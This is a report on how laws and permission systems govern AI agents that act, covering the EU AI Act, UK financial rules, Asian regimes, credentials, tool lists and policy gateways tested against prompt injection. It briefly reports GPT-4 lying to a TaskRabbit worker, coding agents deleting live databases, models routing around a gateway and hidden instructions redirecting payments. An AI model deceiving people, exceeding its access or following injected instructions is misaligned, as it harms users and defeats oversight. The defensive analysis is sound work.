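### Programs and people that carry out the output

Sometimes a model's output takes effect before anyone sees it, even though the user believes the system asks for permission. Claude Code lets users write rules that approve certain commands in advance. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent, because a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a direct command can.

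A user with such a rule approves a category of programs before the model has written them, so no approval step appears. The code may look like the advice a model gives when it prints code for a programmer to copy, but it is already an action. This removes oversight more completely than approval fatigue does, because even an attentive user has nothing to read.

Anthropic's auto mode ignores these broad rules. Its classifier is also supposed to evaluate what a program would do, not just the harmless-looking command that starts it. An inspector could likewise trace what other software does with a model's text.

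Tracing the text is also necessary when one agent instructs another. In Claude Code, the second agent receives the first one's text where a user's request would normally go, so every task looks as though the user authorised it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the instruction at the handover, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user asked for. Without this check, one model's recommendation could become an order to another without anyone deciding that it should.

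A person can also carry out a model's output without really deciding anything. In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4, with help from researchers, got a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker acted on false information about who wanted the puzzle solved.

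Suppose a property company's AI agent pays a locksmith £150 to change the locks on a flat because it has confused the tenant with one who has moved out. Read literally, a rule about systems that act "without a person carrying out the step" would not cover the change of locks, since a locksmith did the work. He could have refused, but he had no way to know the agent had the wrong flat. An action-based trigger would still cover the agent because it sent the payment.

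It is harder to classify an agent that spends no money and only adds a job to the list of the company's caretaker. The entry is closer to advice if the caretaker knows the tenant and can question the job, but closer to a command if the company disciplines caretakers who do not finish their lists. In the second case, the agent acts through the caretaker as a robot acts through its motors.

### A test of real choice

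A person's involvement should make a system advisory only if that person could realistically change the result. Four questions can establish this:

- Does the person have enough time to examine each proposal?
- Can they see the evidence behind it, and not only the recommendation?
- Do they have the authority to refuse or change it, without having to fear the consequences?
- Does the record show that they disagree when the system is wrong?

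Colorado's law supports much of this test. It gives people the right to ask for "meaningful human review" of an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, have suitable training and not default to the software's output. The August draft of the rules would also bar reviewers from using automated decision-making technology in the review and protect them from pressure by managers. The law's definition does not mention time, but a reviewer who has nine seconds for a case can hardly consider the evidence or judge whether to override the decision.

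SCHUFA's credit score would fail the test on information because a bank employee could not see which details had lowered OQ's score. It would also fail on the banks' record, since they almost never lent to people with low scores.

A low rejection rate in the record may simply mean that the system is good. If 2% of version B's proposed payments are wrong, a perfect clerk would reject only that 2%. A company should therefore measure what share of the errors the clerk catches. It can plant errors to do this, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, provided that the software blocks any planted payment the clerk approves. Planting errors also creates a record for a new system that has no history.

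Here is how two companies might use version B, with hypothetical figures.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The clerk approves 400 payments an hour, or one every nine seconds | The clerk approves 30 payments an hour, or one every two minutes |
| Information | The screen shows the supplier's name and the amount | The screen shows the invoice, the original order and any change to the supplier's bank details |
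| Authority | The clerk needs a manager's permission to refuse a payment | The clerk can refuse or correct any payment |
| Record | The clerk caught 1 of 20 planted errors | The clerk caught 17 of 20 planted errors |

At the first company, version B should count as an acting system, because the clerk's click between the proposal and the payment changes almost nothing. At the second company, the clerk makes the decision, so it is fair to treat the software as an adviser.

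Failing any one question should be enough to treat version B as acting. A clerk with plenty of time and a full view of the invoice still has no real choice if a manager overrules every refusal. The answer can also change while the software stays the same. If the second company's invoices tripled and it hired nobody, its clerk would have 40 seconds for each payment, and the company would need to plant errors again to check whether the approval step still worked.

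## How do today's AI laws and regulators treat agents that act?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI agents but has no separate rules for them. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence physical or virtual ...". The definition does not distinguish recommendations from decisions, or physical effects from virtual ones. All four versions of the accounts assistant meet it. The robot vacuum cleaner probably does not, because it follows fixed routines and infers nothing.

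The European Commission considers this definition, together with a separate one for general-purpose models, sufficient to cover agents. It describes its thinking about agents as preliminary and may develop further measures.

### What makes a system high-risk in the EU

Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways for a system to qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second covers uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which has eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing.

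The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* states that a system's intended purpose, as specified by its provider, determines whether it falls under Annex III. Suppose the company with the accounts assistant also buys a program that can only rank job applicants and display the ranking. That program is high-risk because the annex lists recruitment. Version D of the accounts assistant can pay invoices and run code on the company's computers, but it is not high-risk because the annex does not list paying invoices.

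Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by requiring a person to approve the system's output, because human involvement does not affect whether the system's purpose falls under Annex III. The older rules for driving and weapons reduce duties when a person supervises the system, whereas the AI Act makes human oversight one of the duties.

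A provider can still exempt a system with a listed purpose under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
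- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, and does not replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as reliability or performance at work.

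The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly in its draft. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions could be preparatory, but one that recommends what to do in a specific case could not, because the Commission treats such a recommendation as playing a decisive role. This is stricter than the SCHUFA judgment, which depended on evidence that lenders followed the score. Under the draft, a provider that designs a system to recommend an outcome loses this exemption, even if officials often disagree with the recommendations.

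Some systems that act could qualify for the exemption. The draft gives the example of software that flags incomplete application forms so that they go back to the applicant. If that software sent the forms back automatically, it would change something outside itself without a person carrying out the step, but it might still be performing a narrow procedural task. The Act could therefore exempt a system that acts while imposing heavy duties on one that only advises.

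The draft also addresses one way agent developers could avoid the rules. A provider could split a recruitment agent into modules that sort applications, summarise them and schedule interviews, then argue that each performs a minor task. The Commission would assess the modules as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it explicitly applies this principle to agents that coordinate linked actions.

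The provider first decides whether its own system is exempt, which creates a risk of self-serving answers. But it must document its reasons before sale, register the system and give the documentation to the authorities on request. The New York employers who decided that the city's hiring law did not cover their software did not have to tell anyone.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the same product might book travel for one customer and screen job applicants for another. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, another part of the Commission's draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

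If a customer changes an agent's purpose in a way that makes the agent high-risk, the customer takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers should not make such a change.

### Oversight, autonomy and tools

Autonomy matters once a system is high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight that matches the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate, the people responsible must be able to do the following:

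- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of their own tendency to defer to it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

These abilities suit recommendations better than actions. A recruiter can disregard a bad ranking, but cannot recall a rejection email that an agent has already sent. Effective oversight usually has to come before an irreversible action. Article 14 explicitly requires this in one case, the use of AI to identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

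Companies do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. These requirements were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products.

Some of the Act's rules apply to agents at any level of risk. The European Commission highlights the prohibitions on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that interact with people or generate content. These rules can all apply to a chatbot with no tools, so the Act covers some harms from advice that an action-based trigger would miss.

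The Act has a separate set of duties for general-purpose models, such as the language models inside most agents. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the model's level of autonomy, the tools it has access to and its ability to learn new tasks (point (e)).

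This provision comes closest in the Act to making the power to act a trigger, but that power is one of several factors, along with the number of users and the size of the model. The provision also applies to the model and its provider, whereas tools usually belong to a particular deployment. Designation would therefore apply equally to versions A to D of the accounts assistant.

Providers of designated models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code requires every provider to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Under the code, providers should also test how a model behaves when it uses tools over a series of actions, because its answers to single questions may not reveal what it could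 do as an agent.

### Two analyses of the AI Act

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, sort agents into nine categories and identify the laws triggered by the work each category does. They conclude that an agent's legal position depends on where it operates, what external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters much less, because most agents are language models connected to tools. The table summarizes their results.

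| Agent | Typical actions | High-risk under the AI Act? | Examples of other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, issues refunds | Only if involved in credit or insurance decisions | Data protection |
| Recruitment | Ranks candidates, drafts rejections | Yes | Data protection, including limits on automated decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Not normally | Product cybersecurity, if the code goes into products |
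| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | Only if it assesses people's creditworthiness | Data protection, and investment law if it gives investment advice |
| Sales and marketing | Contacts customers, manages advertisements | Not normally | Data protection and electronic privacy |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Only if it feeds into high-risk decisions | Copyright |
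| IT operations | Restarts and repairs computer services | If it manages critical infrastructure | Cybersecurity for essential services |
| Healthcare | Suggests diagnoses, summarises records | Yes, if it meets the definition of a medical device | Medical-device law and data protection |
| Personal assistant | Manages email, books travel | Not normally | Data protection |

Coding agents show that the power to act has little effect on how a system is classified. A program that only ranked applicants for a job at PocketOS would be high-risk, but an agent like the one that deleted the company's live database normally would not be.

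Data protection law applies to almost every category, because agents constantly handle names, emails and financial records. Regulators are already using it. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that it had been engaging with several global technology companies, for which it is the lead EU regulator, about their agents and related model training. But the law applies because an agent handles personal information, so it also covers an agent that only reads a customer's file.

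Nannini and colleagues advise a provider to first list everything its agent does to other systems, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. So even under a law based on purpose, a company may have to find out what its agent can do before it knows which rules apply. A draft EU cybersecurity standard also considers an agent's powers, giving the example of an email agent whose task requires permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

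Nannini and colleagues are less optimistic about agents whose behaviour changes after deployment. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply with the Act if its provider cannot trace those changes. For example, a recruitment agent might remember which candidates managers preferred and gradually favour similar people. Under the Act, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if it is large enough and the original assessment did not anticipate it, and it can then require a new assessment. A provider that cannot trace how the agent has changed cannot show that the original assessment still holds.

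Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the Act's basic design. It tacitly assumes, they say, that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that the companies involved have clearly divided responsibilities. Version D fits none of these assumptions well. It can write new programs for itself, its risks grow if the company gives it access to another database, and its behaviour depends on the model's provider, the agent's provider and the company that set its permissions.

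They also find the Act's performance standards hard to apply. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which is easier to measure for image recognition than for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. Such an agent must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct answer. They argue that the Act's approach to human oversight is also poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

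The two analyses agree that the Act covers agents and is difficult to apply to them. Nannini and colleagues treat the lack of an agent category as a deliberate choice that spares legislators from updating definitions whenever the technology changes. They see the main gap in guidance and technical standards. Gardhouse and colleagues think policymakers need to change course, because rules about individual products will miss risks that arise from how people deploy and combine them.

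The list of actions that Nannini and colleagues recommend is more useful to a company that has to comply by December 2027. Gardhouse and colleagues make the stronger case on whether compliance would control the risks, since a company could comply perfectly and still deploy an agent able to delete its customers' data. Their criticism may understate the problem, because they concentrate on agents that are high-risk and also use a model with systemic risk. The Act applies most fully to those agents, and far fewer duties apply to many of the agents in the table.

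### British finance: rules based on activities

British financial law regulates activities, whatever technology a firm uses. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it is generally a crime to carry on a regulated activity in the UK as a business without authorisation or an exemption. Mills (2026) notes in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, the full report of the Mills Review, that the same rules apply to a bank, an insurer, a technology firm "or even a dentist".

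A savings assistant could involve several of these activities as its provider added features.

| What the assistant does | Activity it would probably involve |
|---|---|
| Shows a customer's balances at three banks | Providing account information |
| Recommends that a particular customer buy a particular fund | Advising on investments |
| Sends the customer's chosen order to a broker | Arranging deals in investments |
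| Chooses, buys and sells funds without asking | Managing investments |
| Starts a transfer from the customer's bank account | Initiating payments |

An activity-based rule differs from an action-based one because advising is itself a regulated activity. A firm that only recommends investments may need authorisation even if its software can't place an order. The power to act matters more to the definition of managing investments, which requires a firm to exercise discretion over someone else's assets. An assistant that chose and traded funds for a customer would meet that definition, but one that only carried out the customer's specific orders probably would not.

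The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applied these rules to agents on 24 November 2026. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator worries most about agents that go beyond informing people to make payments, arrange loans or invest money, quickly and on a large scale.

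In the statement, the FCA tells companies to examine what their products do, but does not create a new category of regulated agent. It warns that calling a business a "technology provider" does not remove the need for authorisation, which may be required for payment services, credit broking, financial advice and financial promotions. The FCA says it will use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without permission.

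A product's legal position can also change. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an application may start by presenting financial information and later gain functions that require authorisation. A company that added payments to the savings assistant would have to reconsider whether it needs authorisation.

Authorised firms remain responsible for AI they buy from others. Albu reports that they must understand how autonomous a system is and what controls it needs, in real time and under stress. They must also prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. A bank, for example, would need to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do and who is liable if the agent makes a mistake. According to Business Quarter, separate FCA guidance for consumers describes two ways to delegate authority, either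 approving each transaction or letting an agent work within set limits. These resemble versions B and C of the accounts assistant.

Mills is also concerned about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can influence financial decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. Around 26% of UK adults trust them for financial advice, but few realise that the usual routes to compensation will not apply. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional regulated advice, so chatbots may also help people who would otherwise get no advice.

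Under recent rules on "targeted support", authorised firms can offer recommendations designed for groups of customers with similar circumstances without giving full individual advice. A general-purpose chatbot may use one person's salary, debts and plans to produce something much more personal while remaining outside the rules. Firms complain that this is unfair competition, and customers who switch to a chatbot may also lose protection.

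Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing these tools within three to six months of the July 2026 report. After the review, the regulator could amend its guidance, ask the government to change which activities require authorisation, or leave the rules unchanged. According to the November statement, AI providers should give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and back them with operational safeguards. Disclaimers alone seem unlikely to give customers enough protection, since those who lose money because of bad advice may still have no ombudsman to complain to.

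Mills also examined how well existing rules would work under each of the five human roles. He found that the regime that holds senior managers personally accountable works well while people are operators, collaborators or consultants, but could work less well once they only approve or observe, because it may become difficult to identify who really controlled a decision. A customer's consent also becomes harder to interpret when an agent makes thousands of small decisions after a single agreement.

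Payment rules have a more immediate problem because, as Mills notes, they assume that a human approves each payment. He suggests letting customers give permission in advance instead, with clear limits and the option to withdraw it. So far, Britain's regulators are adapting existing law and have not proposed a separate law for agents. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (October 2026), a joint statement by the regulators of competition, finance, data protection and communications, explains how existing frameworks apply to personal agents.

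### Singapore, China and Japan

Singapore's guidance on AI agents centers on what an agent has the power to do. In January 2026, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises companies to assess an agent partly by whether it can change data or only read it, which outside systems it can reach, and whether its actions are reversible. It then advises them to limit the agent's tools and access, and to decide which steps need a person's approval.

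Under this approach, version A of the accounts assistant would need much lighter controls than version D. The framework also warns that people may trust an agent too much if it has worked reliably before. But a company would not break the law merely by ignoring the framework.

In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents. Financial firms would assess each use of AI by its potential impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. A bank relies more heavily on an agent that makes payments by itself than on one whose recommendations staff check, so the power to act would affect the assessment, but the guidelines would also cover systems that only advise.

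China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, with extra checks on services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures would therefore cover a public chatbot with no tools, but would generally not cover a company that used version D only for its own accounts, despite the agent's powers.

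An earlier set of Chinese rules, in force since March 2022, covers some systems that act. The rules are about "algorithmic recommendation", but they also apply to algorithms that dispatch work or make decisions. Assigning a delivery, for example, affects a driver's income even if the driver could in theory refuse it. Platforms that use such algorithms to manage workers, such as delivery drivers, must protect those workers' rights when assigning orders and setting pay and hours.

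China also treats conversational AI and physical robots separately. Draft rules from December 2025 address AI that imitates human personality and engages people emotionally, including what a provider should do when a user talks about suicide. A standards framework adopted in February 2026 covers embodied AI. These measures respond to different dangers, and neither is triggered by an AI's general power to change outside systems.

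Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 encourages AI research and use, and asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but the Act contains no fines for AI developers. Its duties do not depend on whether a system advises or acts.

Japanese road law is much more specific. Since April 2023, it has allowed small, remotely operated delivery robots to use pavements at up to 6 km/h if the operator notifies the local authorities. Operators of driverless cars that need no human to take over must get a permit. These duties depend on both a physical body and a particular kind of action, movement through public space. They would not apply to a software agent that controlled a private warehouse from another city.

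### Which rules turn on the power to act

These regimes differ in whether the power to act creates a duty or only affects how strict the controls should be.

| Regime | What brings it into play | Role of the power to act |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Intended use or type of product | Affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Computing power or designation by the Commission | One factor in designation |
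| British financial law | A regulated activity carried on as a business | Direct trigger for some activities, such as initiating payments, but advice is also regulated |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary adoption | Central to assessing risk and setting limits |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering generated content to the public | Not a trigger |
| Japan's road rules | A robot or driverless vehicle on public roads or pavements | Direct trigger, but only for certain vehicles |

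British financial rules and Japanese road law are the clearest examples of binding rules that depend on what a system does. Both apply only to specific actions, as do the older payment and trading rules. Singapore's framework covers the power to act more broadly, but it is voluntary. Under the EU AI Act, that power matters mainly after something else, such as a system's intended use, has brought the system under the stricter rules.

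None of these regimes requires oversight simply because an agent has the power to delete files or run code. Contract, data protection and cybersecurity law may still apply when an agent uses that power badly. But a company that gives an agent access to its database has to rely largely on the permissions and controls that it and its suppliers choose to put in place.

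## How do permission systems limit what an agent can do?

A permission system puts separate software between an agent's request and its effect. When version C of the accounts assistant tries to pay the paper supplier £480, that software can check whose authority the assistant is acting under, whether it may use the payment tool, whether the payment follows the company's rules and whether the company really owes the money. The bank or the supplier can add its own checks. Each check can also leave a record, and some of these records give an auditor or regulator much stronger evidence than others.

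### Credentials and borrowed logins

Version C needs a credential, which is data that a service accepts as evidence of identity or authority, before the bank will act on its instructions. The quickest solution is to give it the finance director's login. The bank would then let the assistant do anything the director can, such as adding payees or raising the transfer limit, even though the assistant only needs to pay approved suppliers. The director's name would also appear on every payment, so nobody could tell later which ones she had made herself.

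In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the standard remedy, the principle of least privilege, under which each program has only the permissions it needs for its job. PocketOS's coding agent had far more permissions than it needed.

Many services apply the principle through OAuth, a protocol for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The director logs in to the bank herself and sees the permissions, called scopes, that the assistant is requesting. One scope might cover reading transactions and another starting payments. If she agrees, the bank issues an access token that works only for those scopes and that the bank can cancel separately.

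The company can also give the assistant its own identity. When the assistant acts for a person, a token can identify both of them, so anyone reading the record can see, for example, that the accounts assistant made a payment on the director's behalf.

Scopes cannot express everything a company cares about. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent whose scope lets it issue refunds up to a set amount. The scope authorises a refund below that amount but does not cover whether a manager should review it or whether the customer has agreed.

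A token can also keep authorizing actions that the person who approved it no longer wants. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical shopper who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. If the shopper approved the agent's access to a shop weeks earlier, the token may still work, and the shop will accept an order. The shop cannot see the instruction not to buy because it stays with the agent's provider.

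Kaul and colleagues propose two levels of permission to reduce this problem. A standing delegation might authorise version C to pay suppliers for a year, but the assistant could not use it to make a payment. Each morning, the company's software would use the delegation to create a second credential that lasted only for that day's run and referred to the current version of the company's rules. If the director lowered the limit from £1,000 to £500 on Tuesday, the new limit would apply on Wednesday without anybody reconfiguring the assistant. They have designed a benchmark for their system but have not reported results.

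*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) measured what identity checks add, using nine incidents reconstructed from an earlier study of agents in a live environment. A policy that examined only the details of each action stopped four of them. The paper's own gateway, which also checked a digital signature on every message from the user, stopped all nine. In the five incidents that the first policy missed, an impostor had asked for something the real owner was entitled to do, so rules about the action alone could not distinguish the impostor from the owner.

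A valid token proves to an outside overseer only that somebody granted an agent a certain kind of access, not that anybody wanted this £480 payment. The overseer also can't rule out theft, because a request made with a stolen token looks the same as a genuine one.

### Tool lists and their labels

Permission systems can also limit which tools the assistant may use. Current agent products often let users sort tools and commands into three groups: those the agent can use freely, those it must ask a person before using, and those it cannot use. In Claude Code, a deny rule takes precedence when several rules apply to the same command. The company could let version C look up orders, make it ask before adding a supplier, and deny it any tool that changes a supplier's bank details.

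*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested a strict form of this approach on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In some trials, an attacker has hidden instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The researchers placed the agent in a compartment connected only to the functions its task needed, and seL4, the core of an operating system, enforced that limit. Under attack, the model tried 2,095 times to call functions outside its compartment, and seL4 blocked every call. This protection works even if the model is completely deceived, but it does not prevent misuse of a function the task requires, such as Version C's payment tool.

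Many tools now come from other companies through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool's developer can label it read-only, meaning it changes nothing, or destructive, meaning it may delete or overwrite something. The default for an unlabeled tool is to assume it may be destructive. An agent product can use these labels to decide when to ask a person for approval.

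The labels are claims by the tool's author, who could mislabel a tool by mistake or on purpose. The protocol includes no test of whether a "read-only" tool leaves data unchanged. Under the protocol, developers should therefore not rely on labels from sources they don't trust. A tool can also change after a company has decided to trust it. Kodathala cites postmark-mcp, a package that had 15 clean releases before a later one added code to steal emails.

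A read-only credential is a much better safeguard than a read-only label. If the look-up tool's credential permits only reading, the accounting system will reject any attempt to change a record, however the tool's author labeled it.

A tool list is one of the easiest controls to inspect because an overseer can read it without understanding the model. It shows which tools the company intended to make available. To learn what the tools actually do, the overseer would have to test them or examine their credentials.

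### Policy checks outside the model

A simple tool list cannot express version C's £1,000 limit, because the limit depends on the details of the payment. Enforcing it takes a policy check, which examines the contents of each tool call. The company's rule might look like this:

```
When the assistant calls the payment tool:
  BLOCK   if the supplier is not in the register
  BLOCK   if the invoice is already paid
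  ASK     if the amount is over £1,000
  ASK     if today's payments would pass £5,000
  PERMIT  otherwise
```

The software applies the first line that fits. It allows the £480 payment if the assistant has paid out no more than £4,520 that day. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes a design in which the software could also rewrite a call instead of blocking it.

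The company could instead put the same rule in the assistant's instructions, but written instructions did not protect the databases at Replit and PocketOS. Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. Among the models that completed all eight, the refusal rate ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. When his gateway checked each call on a separate machine, no dangerous call from any model got through. He acknowledges that a rule prohibiting a tool will obviously block it, but the advantage is that the result no longer depends on which model the company bought.

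A gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala connected his gateway to two agent products but left their built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. One of his remedies is to keep the company's access tokens on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it lacks the credentials to access the bank.

In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection each layer adds. They generated ten sets of 2,000 artificial requests and switched on the checks one after another. More than half of the requests in the main set were attacks. The table gives the averages.

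| Checks in place | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A tool list for each role and limits on restricted data | 70.5% | 0% |
| Also a check that the data belongs to the requester's organisation | 74.3% | 0% |
| Also further policy rules and a risk score | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Also checks on credentials, or on whether the software carrying out the request is unaltered | 77.5% | 4.3% |

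In tests by Ali and colleagues, basic access lists blocked most of the attacks. The later checks blocked few others, though the credential check caught forged credentials that every other rule had let through. The researchers designed both the attacks and the defences and did not test a live model, so the exact percentages may not apply to real agents.

The risk score helps explain why nearly a quarter of the attacks succeeded. It ranges from 0 to 100:

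R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 0.20 × 100 × (1 − trust)

Prompt risk measures signs of manipulation in the text, and compliance risk depends on how sensitive the data is. A request with the maximum prompt risk of 100, user and compliance risks of 50, and a trust level of 0.8 would score 35 + 12.5 + 10 + 4 = 61.5. The software refused only requests that scored above 75, so this one would pass despite its maximum prompt risk.

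Lowering the limit to 60 would stop it. In the main set of requests, the lower limit blocked 83.0% of attacks, up from 74.6%, but it also refused 18.6% of legitimate requests, up from 4.7%. The tradeoff looks much worse when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 requests were attacks, the lower limit would stop about 8 more of them and refuse nearly 14,000 more legitimate requests. The company could send those requests to a clerk instead, but people who have to approve that many tend to stop checking.

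AgentDojo's banking tasks are closer to version C's job. Ali and colleagues used them to test a gateway that allowed payments only to recipients named by the user or already in the organisation's directory. It blocked 143 of 144 attacks and left 15 of 16 legitimate tasks unaffected. But the test replayed scripted tool calls, so it could not show how an agent reacts to a refusal.

Kodathala ran a similar test with two live models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and a list of approved payees. When there was no attack, the gateway reduced the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models because it refused a genuine first payment to a new payee. The gateway had little left to prevent, since neither model had fallen for the attack in 20 trials without it, but it did block seven calls that would have helped the attacker. A company with a stable set of suppliers might accept these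 refusals more readily than one that pays new freelancers every week.

A list of approved suppliers also cannot ensure that the agent pays the right one. *NOMOS* (2026) tested software that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. Without the checks, hidden instructions succeeded in 46.5% of banking trials with one model and 44.1% with another. With the checks, none succeeded in those trials by the criteria of the AgentDojo benchmark, but some payments prompted by the hidden instructions still went to known payees. In a travel task, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned, and the written policy did not forbid this.

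If the company logs each call along with the rule version and facts the software used, an overseer can reapply the rule and confirm that it led to the recorded decision. Reapplying the rule cannot show whether it was sensible or whether some payments bypassed the check.

### Permitted steps in a forbidden sequence

Suppose version C is allowed to read supplier records and also to email outsiders, because suppliers want confirmation of payment. Both permissions are reasonable, but if it reads every supplier's bank details and then emails an unknown address, it may have leaked the details. Kaptein and colleagues use a similar example, a database read followed by an external email, to argue that checking actions one at a time will miss many of the violations companies care about most.

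They propose checking each new action against the path, the full series of steps the agent has taken so far. A policy becomes a function:

π(A, P, s, Σ) = the probability that the next action breaks the policy

Here A is the agent's identity, P is its path, s is the action it proposes and Σ is a record that all the company's agents share. An ordinary tool list uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The shared record matters when one agent reads confidential data and a second agent, which never saw the source, is about to send the data out.

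One policy scores an external message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If the agent has read supplier bank details, which the company rates 4 out of 5, any external email it sends afterward scores 0.8. If it has read only a public price list rated 0, the email scores 0. The software can keep a running record of a few facts, such as the highest rating so far and whether a person has given approval, so it doesn't have to reread all the agent's earlier steps each time.

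The software then combines the scores from all the policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

If a second policy gives the email a score of 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Depending on thresholds the company sets, the software allows the action, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" it, which could mean asking a person or giving the agent a hint about how to comply.

The formula can produce odd results when a company has many policies. Twenty policies that each score a harmless action at 0.05 give it a combined score of 0.64, which might be enough to stop it. The multiplication also assumes that violations of different policies are independent, though policies about similar risks will often overlap. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that policies can interact badly, and that current scores indicate seriousness, not true probabilities. They recommend first running a new policy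 in a mode that records what it would have done but blocks nothing. They report no experiments, and two of them are affiliated with a company that is developing such a system.

Experiments elsewhere support the general argument but show that it is hard to apply. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated a completely compromised model in 609 AgentDojo trials and found that 18 attacks succeeded despite limits on what the agent could do. Four of them succeeded because nobody had written a rule against the combination of actions they used.

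A broader defence is information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts what an agent may do with it. In *SPA* (2026), adding it stopped the last four successful attacks in 949 trials, but the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 53% to 29%. These tasks typically failed because the software refused to pass text from an untrusted source to a more trusted tool. Version C would run into this rule constantly, since the amount and reference for each payment come from an invoice that an outsider wrote.

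How much a permission rule interferes with ordinary tasks depends heavily on how the rule works. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent using the older model GPT-4o completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under one information-flow policy, 62.5% under a policy based on the data's origin, and 83.7% with a simple filter that selected tools to suit each request.

An overseer checking whether agents followed a rule about sequences of actions needs a record of the whole sequence, including what other agents did. That record would contain some of the bank details the rule is meant to protect, so the company also has to control access to it.

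### Evidence before action

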